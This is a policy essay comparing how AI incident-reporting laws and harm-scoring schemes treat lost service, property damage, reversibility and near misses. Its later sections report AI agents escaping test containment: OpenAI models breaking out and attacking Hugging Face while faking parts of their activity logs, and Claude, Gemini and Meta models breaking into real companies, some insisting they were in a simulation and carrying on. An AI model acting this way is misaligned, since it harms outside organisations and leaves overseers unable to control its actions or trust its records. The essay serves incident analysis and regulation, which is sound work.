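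The bill's history supports the same conclusion. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described a draft that covered "damage to rights in money or property". This is wider, since it includes the loss of money someone had a right to, even if nothing she owns is damaged. The Legislature changed this wording and much else before it passed the bill.

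| | Draft of July 2025 | Law as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths or serious injuries | more than 100 | more than 50 |
| Loss of more than $1 billion | "damage to rights in money or property" | "damage to, or loss of, property" |
| Harm may arise from | a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | a single incident |
| Cyberattacks covered | any that the model conducts or assists | those it carries out without meaningful human oversight |
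| Someone steals or alters the model's weights | always reportable | reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Falls in the value of equity | no exclusion | excluded |

The casualty threshold is the only requirement that became easier to meet. The other changes narrow the law, and several exclude non-bodily losses. Because a "course of conduct" no longer counts, losses from monthly power cuts could not be added together to reach $1 billion, even if lost service were property.

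Because the definition excludes equity, a crash in share prices does not count, whatever its size. Other intangible losses presumably do count, since lawmakers excluded no other intangible property and would not have needed to exclude shares if property meant only things people can touch.

### When a loss of control is reportable

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The table lists two of the four kinds, the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and a loss of control. The other two are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased.

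A loss of control that hurts nobody can therefore be reportable, but only under one of the other headings. If a model evaded its developer's control and destroyed $2 billion of property, the incident would count as a catastrophic risk that had materialised. If the model destroyed $900 million of property and hurt nobody, the incident would not count unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law requires. A loss of control that broke one person's wrist would count without any deception, because the law sets no minimum for bodily injury. This is probably the clearest example in AI law of putting physical harm first.

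Legislators seem to have reached this position more through bargaining than through moral argument. According to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", partly by limiting some kinds of incident to those that result in actual harm. The law's whistleblower section keeps part of the wider version, still counting a theft of model weights that leads to a loss of property as an incident. This difference has little practical effect, since that definition mainly helps to decide which employees are protected.

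The first serious case under the reporting rule came when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a state emergency official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached much the same conclusion in July. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the attack had injured nobody and cost little money. The fourth kind, deception, requires no actual harm, but public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Mission Local later reported that they had faked parts of their activity logs. Deception must also meet a condition that depends on the definition of catastrophic risk.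 Arnold and Llerena thought this condition the hardest to meet, because a break-in of this kind falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage.

The Office of Emergency Services defended the result by saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why bodily injury should be the test. Arnold and Llerena point out that if developers have to report only mass casualties and enormous losses, they will tell the government what it already knows.

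New York and Illinois have adopted the same definitions, almost word for word, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both define property as tangible or intangible, and both treat a loss of control as reportable in itself only if it causes death or bodily injury. New York also excludes lost equity value, as did an earlier version of the Illinois bill. The main difference from California is that developers in both states have 72 hours to report, rather than 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate.

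California may change its rules first. In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). But only the Legislature can rewrite the definitions in the law. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, though only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. Nobody has a similar duty to review what counts as property or as a critical safety incident.

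### Disabled systems in the law of war

Military lawyers have a similar dispute about cyber operations. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects, and attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, defines attacks as "acts of violence". If an operation that switches off a power grid is not an attack, most of these limits do not apply to it.

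The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of international lawyers at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, defines a cyber attack as an operation that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Members of the group disagreed about whether a system that has only stopped working is damaged. Most thought it is if repairing it requires replacing physical components. Some of them also included cases that require reinstalling the operating system or particular data. A few thought the method of repair irrelevant, because an object that people cannot use is damaged however it was disabled. The majority would not classify an operation as an attack if it blocked email across a whole country but left the equipment intact.

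Some states define an attack more narrowly. Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, said in 2020 that an operation is an attack only if it is likely to cause physical damage, and that a loss of function is not enough. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* gives a minor, brief disruption of internet services as an example of an operation that is not an attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets this body of law, took the opposite position in 2019. It holds that an operation designed to disable a computer or network is an attack, whether it uses bombs or code. Otherwise, it argues, armed forces could shut down a civilian electricity or banking network without applying the rules that protect civilians. It also relies on the treaty's definition of a military objective, which includes "neutralization" as well as destruction. That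 word would be hard to explain if only operations that cause physical damage counted as attacks.

In a statement the same year, France's Ministry of the Armies said it regards an operation as an attack if the target no longer provides its intended service, whether temporarily or permanently, reversibly or not. Temporary or reversible effects count only if the other side has to act to restore the system, such as by repairing equipment, replacing a part or reinstalling a network.

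The stricter states have a humanitarian argument of their own. A commander who can silence a military transmitter for an hour with code may not need to bomb it, and heavy legal limits on using code might lead her to bomb it instead. This is a good argument for operations that replace bombing, but it is weak for operations against a civilian grid that nobody would have bombed, because there a narrow definition of attack lets planners leave the effects on civilians out of their calculations. For a grid, the French position seems better because it takes account of lost service without treating every brief outage as an attack.

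### Physical damage as a stand-in for harm

The disagreement in Tallinn concerns acts of war, but it exposes a weakness in the physical test that AI assessors also face. Suppose two agents each disable a water company's pump controllers for a day. One corrupts settings that engineers can reload from a laptop. The other corrupts the controllers' built-in software so badly that engineers have to replace the circuit boards. Households lose water for a day in both cases, but a physical test would count equipment damage only in the second. That distinction depends on how the engineers made the repair, which doesn't matter to the households.

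The test also goes wrong in the other direction. An agent that deletes a cancer ward's only copy of its treatment plans does no physical damage, while one that crashes an empty warehouse robot destroys equipment. Anyone who puts physical harm to people first should worry more about the deletion. Power cuts can kill people too, so the same concern is a reason to record large losses of service before any deaths are confirmed.

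Supporters of putting physical harm first usually reply that a rule needs a test people can check. A developer with 72 hours to report has no time to commission an economic study, and two officials might never agree on whether an event did "serious harm to people". On this argument, physical damage is only a rough substitute for serious harm, but most people can recognise it, which makes it better than a more precise test that nobody can apply. A speed limit is also a poor measure of dangerous driving, but drivers know what it requires and the police can enforce it.

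This is the best argument for including equipment, but it supports having some simple rule more than it supports this one. Lost service can be counted too. US electricity companies have to notify the Department of Energy if more than 50,000 customers lose service for an hour or more, whether or not anything broke. OUTAGE, in which 500,000 customers lose service for nine hours, would clearly qualify. Physical damage is also harder to recognise than the reply implies. The lawyers in Tallinn could not agree whether a computer that needs a new operating system is damaged. The three states' billion-dollar test already requires an estimate of the value of intangible property, which is often harder than counting customers.

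There is a strong case for putting death and injury first, but a much weaker one for ranking equipment damage above lost service, because the moral argument does not cover equipment and other harms are about as easy to verify.

### How the three cases rank

TRANSFORMER comes first on this view if the size thresholds are set aside, because the agent destroyed an $8 million piece of equipment and the owner can prove it.

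RECORDS comes second under SB 53's definition, because the records are probably intangible property and the agent has damaged or destroyed them. An assessor who requires physical damage would record no harm. The EU directive excludes property that people use only for professional purposes, so it would not cover the distributor's customer records or the transformer.

OUTAGE ranks last, although it costs the most at the assumed prices. The power cut damaged no property, and most of the customers' losses are of the kind that Denning thought they should bear themselves. One serious injury, such as from a fall on an unlit staircase, would move OUTAGE to the top.

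Even without an injury, OUTAGE ranks last only if assessors ignore spoiled food. US food-safety agencies advise that a closed refrigerator keeps food safe for about four hours without power. If 400,000 of the customers are households and each throws away $20 of food, they lose $8 million of tangible property, which equals the price of the transformer.

SB 53 would probably not cover any of the three cases as a catastrophic risk, even if each were a thousand times larger. An agent that makes a mistake while using the maintenance rights it was given has not carried out a cyberattack, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control. A regulator might still call the mistake a "loss of control", which the law leaves undefined. The developer would then have to report OUTAGE if even one customer was injured, but the report could leave out the other 499,999 customers.

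## The view that all losses belong on one scale

Some assessors think the size of a harm depends only on what people lose, so an assessor should add up how many people an event affected, for how long, what it cost them and what it did to their health. They would give no separate weight to whether anything broke or whether engineers could fix it. In OUTAGE, they would start with the 499,999 customers who weren't injured, because a report that mentions only the one who was injured omits nearly everything the agent did to people.

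A household without electricity for nine hours loses the same heating and working time whether the cause was an open switch or a melted cable. If the cable takes longer to fix, the assessor counts the extra hours, and adds the price of a new cable to the total. These two figures cover the whole loss, so the assessor doesn't need a separate measure of physical damage.

### Why a discount for reversibility counts the repair twice

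The same reasoning applies to reversibility. Being able to undo a disruption lowers the calculated total harm by shortening the disruption and reducing the loss that remains afterward.

In OUTAGE, engineers restored the power after 9 hours, and the loss came to $45 million. At the same hourly rate, a three-week outage would have caused a loss of $2.52 billion, so the quick repair has already cut the figure by 98%. An assessor who then halved the $45 million because the disruption was reversible would record $22.5 million, although the customers' losses had not changed.

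The argument depends on the assessor having a figure for every part of the sum. Nobody has put a value on the 10,000 lost records in RECORDS, so a premium for irreversibility there is a rough guess at the missing number, which is better than entering zero. The argument is also compatible with Arrow and Fisher's option value, which someone deciding what to do next can add to the sum.

### How outage rules count people, hours and money

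Regulators who deal with outages already work much like this. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, rewards or penalises electricity distributors based partly on how many minutes of supply their customers lose. It gives planned interruptions half the weight of unplanned ones and makes exceptions for events such as severe storms, but the weight does not depend on whether any equipment broke.

EU cybersecurity law uses a broader list. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, requires companies to report significant incidents. An incident is significant, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, if it causes, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable material or non-material damage to others. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets numerical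 thresholds for cloud services, data centres, search engines and other digital providers. Banks and other financial firms follow a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets its thresholds.

| Main criteria | Cloud provider under NIS2 | Financial firm under DORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | complete outage of more than 30 minutes | incident of more than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime in a critical service |
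| People | limited service for over an hour for more than 5% of EU users or 1 million, whichever is smaller | more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 |
| Money | direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower | costs and losses above €100,000 |
| Health | a death, or considerable damage to someone's health | no criterion |
| Data | malicious compromise, or any compromise affecting more than 5% of EU users or 1 million | any effect on data that hurts the firm's business objectives or its compliance |
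| Geography | no criterion | an effect in two or more member states |
| How they combine | any one is enough | a critical service, plus two thresholds or a malicious break-in that may lead to data loss |

Only the health criterion concerns physical harm, and under either law a company may have to report a disruption that is fully reversible and damages nothing. Suppose a bank's payment service fails for three hours, 150,000 clients cannot pay, and every payment later goes through. The bank has passed two of DORA's thresholds and must report a major incident. When assessing data losses, the European Commission treats data made "temporarily or permanently inaccessible" alike.

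The DORA rules also avoid some errors of a simpler count. They count downtime until the firm has cleared any backlog that delays payments, even if the system is already running again. Firms add up overtime, lost revenue, customer compensation and similar costs without subtracting money they later recover. Otherwise a well-insured bank could report a smaller incident than an uninsured one with the same failure.

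Both sets of rules also cover repeated incidents, which the AI Act's test for infrastructure does not. Under the NIS2 rules, small incidents count together as one significant incident if at least two occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly exceed the threshold for financial loss. DORA has a similar rule. If an agent's recurring fault cost a cloud provider €100,000 a month, the provider would have to report it in the sixth month, when the total passed €500,000, or sooner if 5% of its turnover were less than that.

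These rules show that regulators can measure hours, users and costs whatever form the damage takes, but they don't provide a single scale because they don't set how many hours of disruption are as bad as one death. A reporting rule doesn't need to set this, since it only has to separate the incidents worth reporting from the rest.

### Recoverability as one factor among several

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does combine different factors in one number. In its National Cyber Incident Scoring System, an analyst rates an incident on eight factors. They include how badly services suffered, what information was lost, how far other sectors depend on the victim, and recoverability. CISA gives each answer points, multiplies them by a weight for that factor, and rescales the sum to run from 0 to 100:

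score = 100 × (weighted sum − lowest possible sum) ÷ (highest possible sum − lowest possible sum)

Recoverability has four grades: an organisation can predict its recovery time with existing resources, can predict it only with extra resources, cannot predict it, or cannot recover, for instance because thieves have published the stolen data. An incident that is easy to recover from scores lower on this factor but can still score highly on the others.

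None of CISA's eight factors measures how many hours a service was down, so recoverability partly stands in for duration. The weight on recoverability therefore isn't simply the double counting that supporters of one scale object to. If CISA added a factor for hours, it would have a good reason to reduce that weight.

### The Cyber Monitoring Centre's money scale

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, comes closest to measuring disruptions in a single currency. It places each event on a grid by total loss and by the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000 in their UK operations, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). Category 5, the highest, means a loss above £5 billion and more than 136,000 such organisations. Category 1 starts at £100 million, according to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*.

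The Cyber Monitoring Centre's loss estimates include interrupted business, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and interruptions at suppliers, which are four of the six measures listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. An attack in August 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for several weeks. The Centre estimated the loss at about £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations and put the event in category 3, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025). National Technology News' *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event* reports that the Centre chose category 2 for the April 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op, which cost an estimated £270 million to £440 million.

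The Centre also rated some earlier events. It put the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 in category 3, above the attacks on MOVEit and Synnovis, according to Computer Weekly. CrowdStrike's faulty security update disrupted Windows computers around the world, but there was no attacker and technicians could get the computers working again. In the MOVEit attack, criminals stole data from many organisations, and nobody can make that data secret again. An assessor who gave special weight to irreversible harm might well have reversed the order.

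The Centre's scale fits the Synnovis case less well. Synnovis runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later said that a delayed test result during the attack had contributed to a patient's death. *A Cyber-Richter Scale* (Muncaster, 2025) reports that the Centre's totals leave out effects on individuals, legal liability and fines. These exclusions make sense for a scale that insurers want to use, but they mean that it does not measure all losses. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on cyber security, puts an attack in its top category if sustained disruption leads to "severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life". It therefore takes deaths into account, but it does not say how large an economic loss would be as serious as a death.

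Pricing losses also takes time. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, the Centre's committee has 30 days to assess an event, whereas an AI developer in New York will have 72 hours to report one. An assessor can first report how many customers were affected and for how many hours, then add a price later.

### A five-level scale for AI risks

AI researchers have tried to put a much wider range of harms on one scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely she thought each level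 was by 2030. The levels cover ten kinds of harm. Three of the columns are:

| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure damage | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, negligible | minor injuries at most | at most a brief, localised disruption, such as a short failure of traffic control or a local power cut | under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | moderate to significant local disruption, such as regional traffic problems or a city-wide power cut | $10,000 to $1 million |
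| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | widespread regional disruption or failure of critical services, such as several towns losing services or hospitals unable to function | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | regional to national collapse, such as several cities without power or a nationwide internet blackout | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | continental to global collapse, such as several countries without power | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

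Only the column for environmental damage, which is not shown here, mentions reversibility, so a power cut is not rated lower for being repairable. Supporters of one scale would want that, but they would also want duration included, and the infrastructure column mentions it only through the word "brief" at level 1. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 and had most of it back by the next morning. Taken literally, "several countries without power" puts that blackout at level 5, the same level as a million deaths. A Spanish employers' federation estimated the cost to Spain at about €1.6 billion, which is level 4.

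Each row also implies a dollar value for a life. Level 3 runs from one casualty or $1 million to 99 casualties or $100 million, so a casualty corresponds to about $1 million. The top of level 4 is a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. At the start of level 5, the value is $100,000 per death. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023. NotPetya, malware that US officials estimated did about $10 billion in damage, is at the top of level 4, as is an event that kills a million people.

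Placing a city-wide power cut beside a loss of at most $1 million gives it a very low dollar value. If OUTAGE is such a cut, each of its 4.5 million customer-hours would be worth at most 22 cents. At the assumed $10 per customer-hour, OUTAGE belongs one level higher.

Saeri and colleagues say that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent, and that agreeing on a better scale would need a separate study, so it would be unfair to treat these rates as their considered views. They raised the financial threshold for level 5 from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion doesn't fall under any level. The mismatches still affect what the results mean. The experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of reaching level 5 by 2030 if nobody takes further precautions,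 but some of them may have been thinking of a million deaths and others of a large blackout.

### What merging separate scores loses

Some incident databases avoid these rates of exchange by never combining the scores. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rates every incident on ten kinds of harm, with separate scores for infrastructure, property and financial harm. It also separates harm the incident caused directly, harm that followed indirectly, and harm the rater infers from the description. In a power cut, the lost supply would be direct harm to infrastructure, and a fall on a dark staircase would be indirect physical harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a version with 1,498 incidents and 44,940 scores.

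Giudici and colleagues argue that combining different kinds of harm into a single score loses information. They measured how concentrated each kind of harm is, meaning how much its incidents cluster at a few levels of severity. Infrastructure and property harm were among the five most concentrated kinds, but financial harm was not. Merging the three into one economic score would have hidden this difference. High concentration does not mean that the harm is severe, and they suggest only that these kinds may deserve a closer look.

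Combining infrastructure and property scores into one number can hide which kind of harm occurred. On the five-level scale, TRANSFORMER would score 1 for infrastructure and 3 for property. If an agent stopped hospitals in several towns from functioning but broke nothing, that event would score 3 for infrastructure and 1 for property. The two events have the same average and maximum, but the first calls for spare transformers and the second for better hospital backups.

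This is a good reason to keep the separate scores, but not a reason to avoid calculating a total as well. Readers can add up the separate scores later, but they can't work them out from a total alone.

### Adding up levels

Even an assessor who has the separate scores cannot simply add them, because levels 1 to 5 rank severity without showing how much worse one level is than another. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Saeri and colleagues nevertheless report average severities, such as 3.49 for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. A risk with equal chances of level 1 and level 5 averages 3, the same as a risk that is certain to reach level 3. Yet the first risk's expected financial loss is at least $50 billion, while the second's is at most $100 million.

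In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) respond by using only the order of the levels, without assuming any distance between them. They compare kinds of harm by how their incidents are distributed across the levels. They defend this partly because precise scores are often arbitrary, and note that curators of one AI incident database often rate the same incident differently. In their tests, the ranking of the kinds of harm stayed the same when they added errors to the ratings.

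That helps an authority decide which kind of harm to look at first. It cannot show how many city-wide power cuts are as bad as one national collapse, which someone adding up losses needs to know. A simpler solution is to record customers, hours, dollars and injuries, add up each one, and convert the totals to a level only at the end. Ten events like OUTAGE would then cost $450 million and reach level 4, which an assessor who had recorded only ten level 3s could not work out.

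### Poor victims

Measuring losses in money can understate the harm to people who own little, because they have little money or property to lose. When the power fails, a restaurant may lose thousands of dollars of stock and a poor family $40 of food, but the family's loss may be harder to bear. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's £1,000 minimum has a similar effect, since a corner shop that loses £900 does not count as an affected organisation.

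A flat price per customer-hour removes some of the bias, since an hour without power then costs $10 in both rich and poor districts. Assessors can go further by giving more weight to poorer people's losses. The UK Treasury's guidance on public spending has suggested calculating this weight by dividing the median income by the victim's income and raising the result to the power of 1.3. For a household on half the median income, the weight is 2 to the power of 1.3, or about 2.5, so its $10 loss counts as roughly $25. A household on twice the median income gets a weight of about 0.4.

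So the objection justifies correcting the prices, but not giving up on adding the losses together. The correction requires knowing who lost service. A distributor may know this about its own customers, but an AI developer on the other side of the world probably won't.

### Deaths, rights and trust

Scanlon's example of Jones in the transmitter room is harder to answer. At $13.2 million per death and $10 per customer-hour, one death equals 1.32 million customer-hours, and OUTAGE is as bad as about 3.4 deaths. Many people would deny that any number of evenings without power is as bad as a death.

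Supporters of one scale can reply that people make this trade for themselves. Each customer in OUTAGE lost $90 on average. By the Department of Transportation's valuation, avoiding a risk of death of about 1 in 147,000 is worth $90, and people accept risks of about that size for convenience. This argument is persuasive when a planner is choosing between small risks spread over everyone, but much less persuasive after the event, when the person who died is known and the others have only been inconvenienced. An assessor who isn't persuaded can report deaths on a separate line and still add up everything else.

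Rights and trust are different again, because governments have no standard price for them. An agent that cuts off districts by household income, as in the draft EU guidance, may cause the same loss in customer-hours as one that chooses at random, but most people would think the first case worse. A defender of one scale might answer that refusing to set a price doesn't avoid the comparison. Saeri and colleagues put systematic voter suppression at the same level as 1 to 99 casualties, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Anyone who sets a threshold for several kinds of harm has to make such judgements, and writing them down lets others dispute them.

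That is true, but a made-up price for trust can also produce a precise-looking total that hides disagreement about what trust is worth. It seems better to add up lost service, property damage, restoration costs and ordinary financial losses, where people can at least argue about evidence, and to list violations of rights beside the total. This gives up part of the claim that all losses belong on one scale, but it still allows power cuts to be compared with broken equipment.

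### OUTAGE comes first

The existing schemes are too coarse to rank the three cases. A bank that had equivalent incidents would probably have to report all three under DORA, and all three fall far below the Cyber Monitoring Centre's minimum of £100 million. On the five-level scale, the priced losses in each case rate level 3.

At the assumed prices, OUTAGE is worse, costing $45 million against $8.45 million for TRANSFORMER. The risk of a second fault while the distributor waits for its new transformer would add to TRANSFORMER's total, but it would have to add $36.55 million to make the two equal. That would require about an 81% chance of another power cut as large as OUTAGE. Health effects probably widen the gap, since OUTAGE leaves a hundred times as many customers without power for the same nine hours.

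RECORDS has only $3 million of priced losses, so its rank depends on how the wrong and missing data affected people. It would overtake TRANSFORMER if those effects came to more than about $11 per customer, and OUTAGE if they came to more than $84. Three weeks with a misspelt address would not harm most customers. But if the errors led the distributor to cut off households that had paid their bills, or to lose track of who depends on medical equipment, the effects could easily exceed $84 per customer.

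## The view that small disruptions count mainly as warnings

If a technician had noticed the agent's command in OUTAGE and cancelled it before anyone lost power, an assessor who adds up losses would have recorded zero instead of $45 million. But the agent would have made the same error with the same permissions, and the distributor would have nearly as much reason to worry about the agent's next error.

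Some assessors conclude that a small disruption matters mainly as evidence. They would record each event's severity (what people lost) separately from its warning value (how far the event should change people's expectations of later harm). Reversibility can usually reduce only the severity. The off-site backups saved PocketOS from a much larger loss, but they are not evidence of how the agent would treat the next company's database. The exception is when an agent checks for a backup before it acts, because its choice of a reversible action is then evidence of care.

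Adding the risk that a disruption reveals to the loss it caused would count useful news as damage. Suppose OUTAGE leads the distributor to raise its estimate of the chance that the agent will cause a $4.5 billion blackout within a year from 1% to 3%. Its estimate of the expected loss rises by $90 million, twice the $45 million that OUTAGE cost. But OUTAGE did not create that risk. The agent was just as dangerous the day before, when nobody knew, and the distributor is better off for finding out if it then fixes the fault.

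### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) also separates actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, while an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Both categories have a "serious" grade, and incidents have a third grade, "AI disaster".

These labels put each event in one category, depending on whether harm occurred. The label for a brief power cut does not show whether the cut could easily have been a hundred times worse.

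The OECD's monitor of news events has not applied this boundary consistently. In August 2026 it made two entries for one event, in which a Meta model entered another company's computers during a test. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) classes the event as an incident even though "no actual damage occurred", because it counts an attack as a harm in itself. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) also classes it as an incident, but because it harmed property and disrupted operations. Both explanations are AI-generated, and neither is the OECD's official view. An assessor who rated harm and warning separately could have recorded a small or uncertain loss and a substantial warning without stretching the meaning of harm.

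A near miss is an event that did little harm but could have done much more. Near misses have a minor place in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to act legal, data on near misses is part of the ninth item in a serious-incident report, and the initial report needs only the first seven. A developer with fifty near misses and no serious incident would therefore have nothing to report under the measure on serious incidents. The code also lists near misses as a possible reason for a developer to reassess its own safety framework. That helps the developer learn, but it does little for a competitor running the same faulty test.

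### Near-miss reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

Two years later the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes their names before passing on information about the hazards. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

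Near misses sometimes seem to make airlines safer. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, analysed data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those with no clear sign of danger, even though the next such event might end in a crash.

A disruption that engineers repair within hours is probably more like the second kind. If AI companies behave as airlines did, somebody will have to explain what could have happened in such events, as well as collect reports of them.

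### Security tests that reached real companies

Several near misses in 2026 began as security tests. AI developers often test a model's hacking ability with a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises, ran some with an internet connection that should not have been there.

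After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in July and a fourth in August in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In all four, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes the cases.

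Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during a cybersecurity test involving Irregular, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Meta confirmed a case of its own to Fortune (2026). An unnamed source told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that Meta's model had also changed the internal systems of the company it hacked.

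| Model | Reported effect | Response to signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems; entered a security company's database | insisted it was in a simulation and continued |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | downloaded one company's user data and deleted records | recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
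| Anthropic, internal research model | broke into one company's system | eventually stopped |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | broke into outside systems | had tried to abandon the task, but could not |
| Google, Gemini | entered three companies' systems | stopped |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | entered one company's systems and reportedly changed them | unclear |

As far as anyone knows, these events injured nobody and broke no equipment. In July, Anthropic considered the most serious effect to be Opus 4.7's access to several hundred rows of a company's live data, along with passwords and similar credentials. The malicious software was publicly available for less than an hour. When Anthropic tried to contact the victims in its first three cases, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. An assessor would rate these events far below OUTAGE on severity, though the loss of secrecy is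 permanent, as it was in the MOVEit attack.

### Why Anthropic changed its reading

At first, Anthropic mostly blamed the test setup. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. The models had been misinformed about the internet connection, so it seemed arguably reasonable for them to assume that real companies were made up for the test.

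By September, Anthropic had decided that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic also regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the test and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the test, without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

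Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking far less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped by itself, but this was partly luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns. The outcome of a single event can therefore be misleading. Gemini also stopped, but without similar reruns it is hard to know how reliably it would do so again.

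Anthropic thinks this kind of misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and it found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. But it calls the incidents "valuable warning shots", because the same failings in a more capable model could do much more harm.

### When a small event predicts a large one

How much an assessor should learn from a break-in depends on how often a careful model would also break in during the same test. Suppose she initially puts a 10% chance on a model being reckless enough to do serious damage if it gets wider access. If a reckless model would break into a real company in 60% of such tests and a careful one in 10%, a single break-in raises the chance that the model is reckless to 40%. But if the test is so misleading that a careful model would break in half the time, the chance rises only to about 12%.

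The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes Anthropic's four cases to a problem with the supply of tests rather than to four independent model failures. This explanation weakens the warning, and it is right about the setup. Anthropic's four cases, Google's three and Meta's one all involved Irregular's exercises, so the eight cases amount to roughly one warning about test security. Anthropic agrees that its own cases would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

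However, the shared fault doesn't explain why some models stopped and others went on. Nor does it explain the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models had to break out of an isolated environment first. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the models carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days and compromised credentials on four other platforms. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect similar incidents if developers do nothing beyond improving their security controls.

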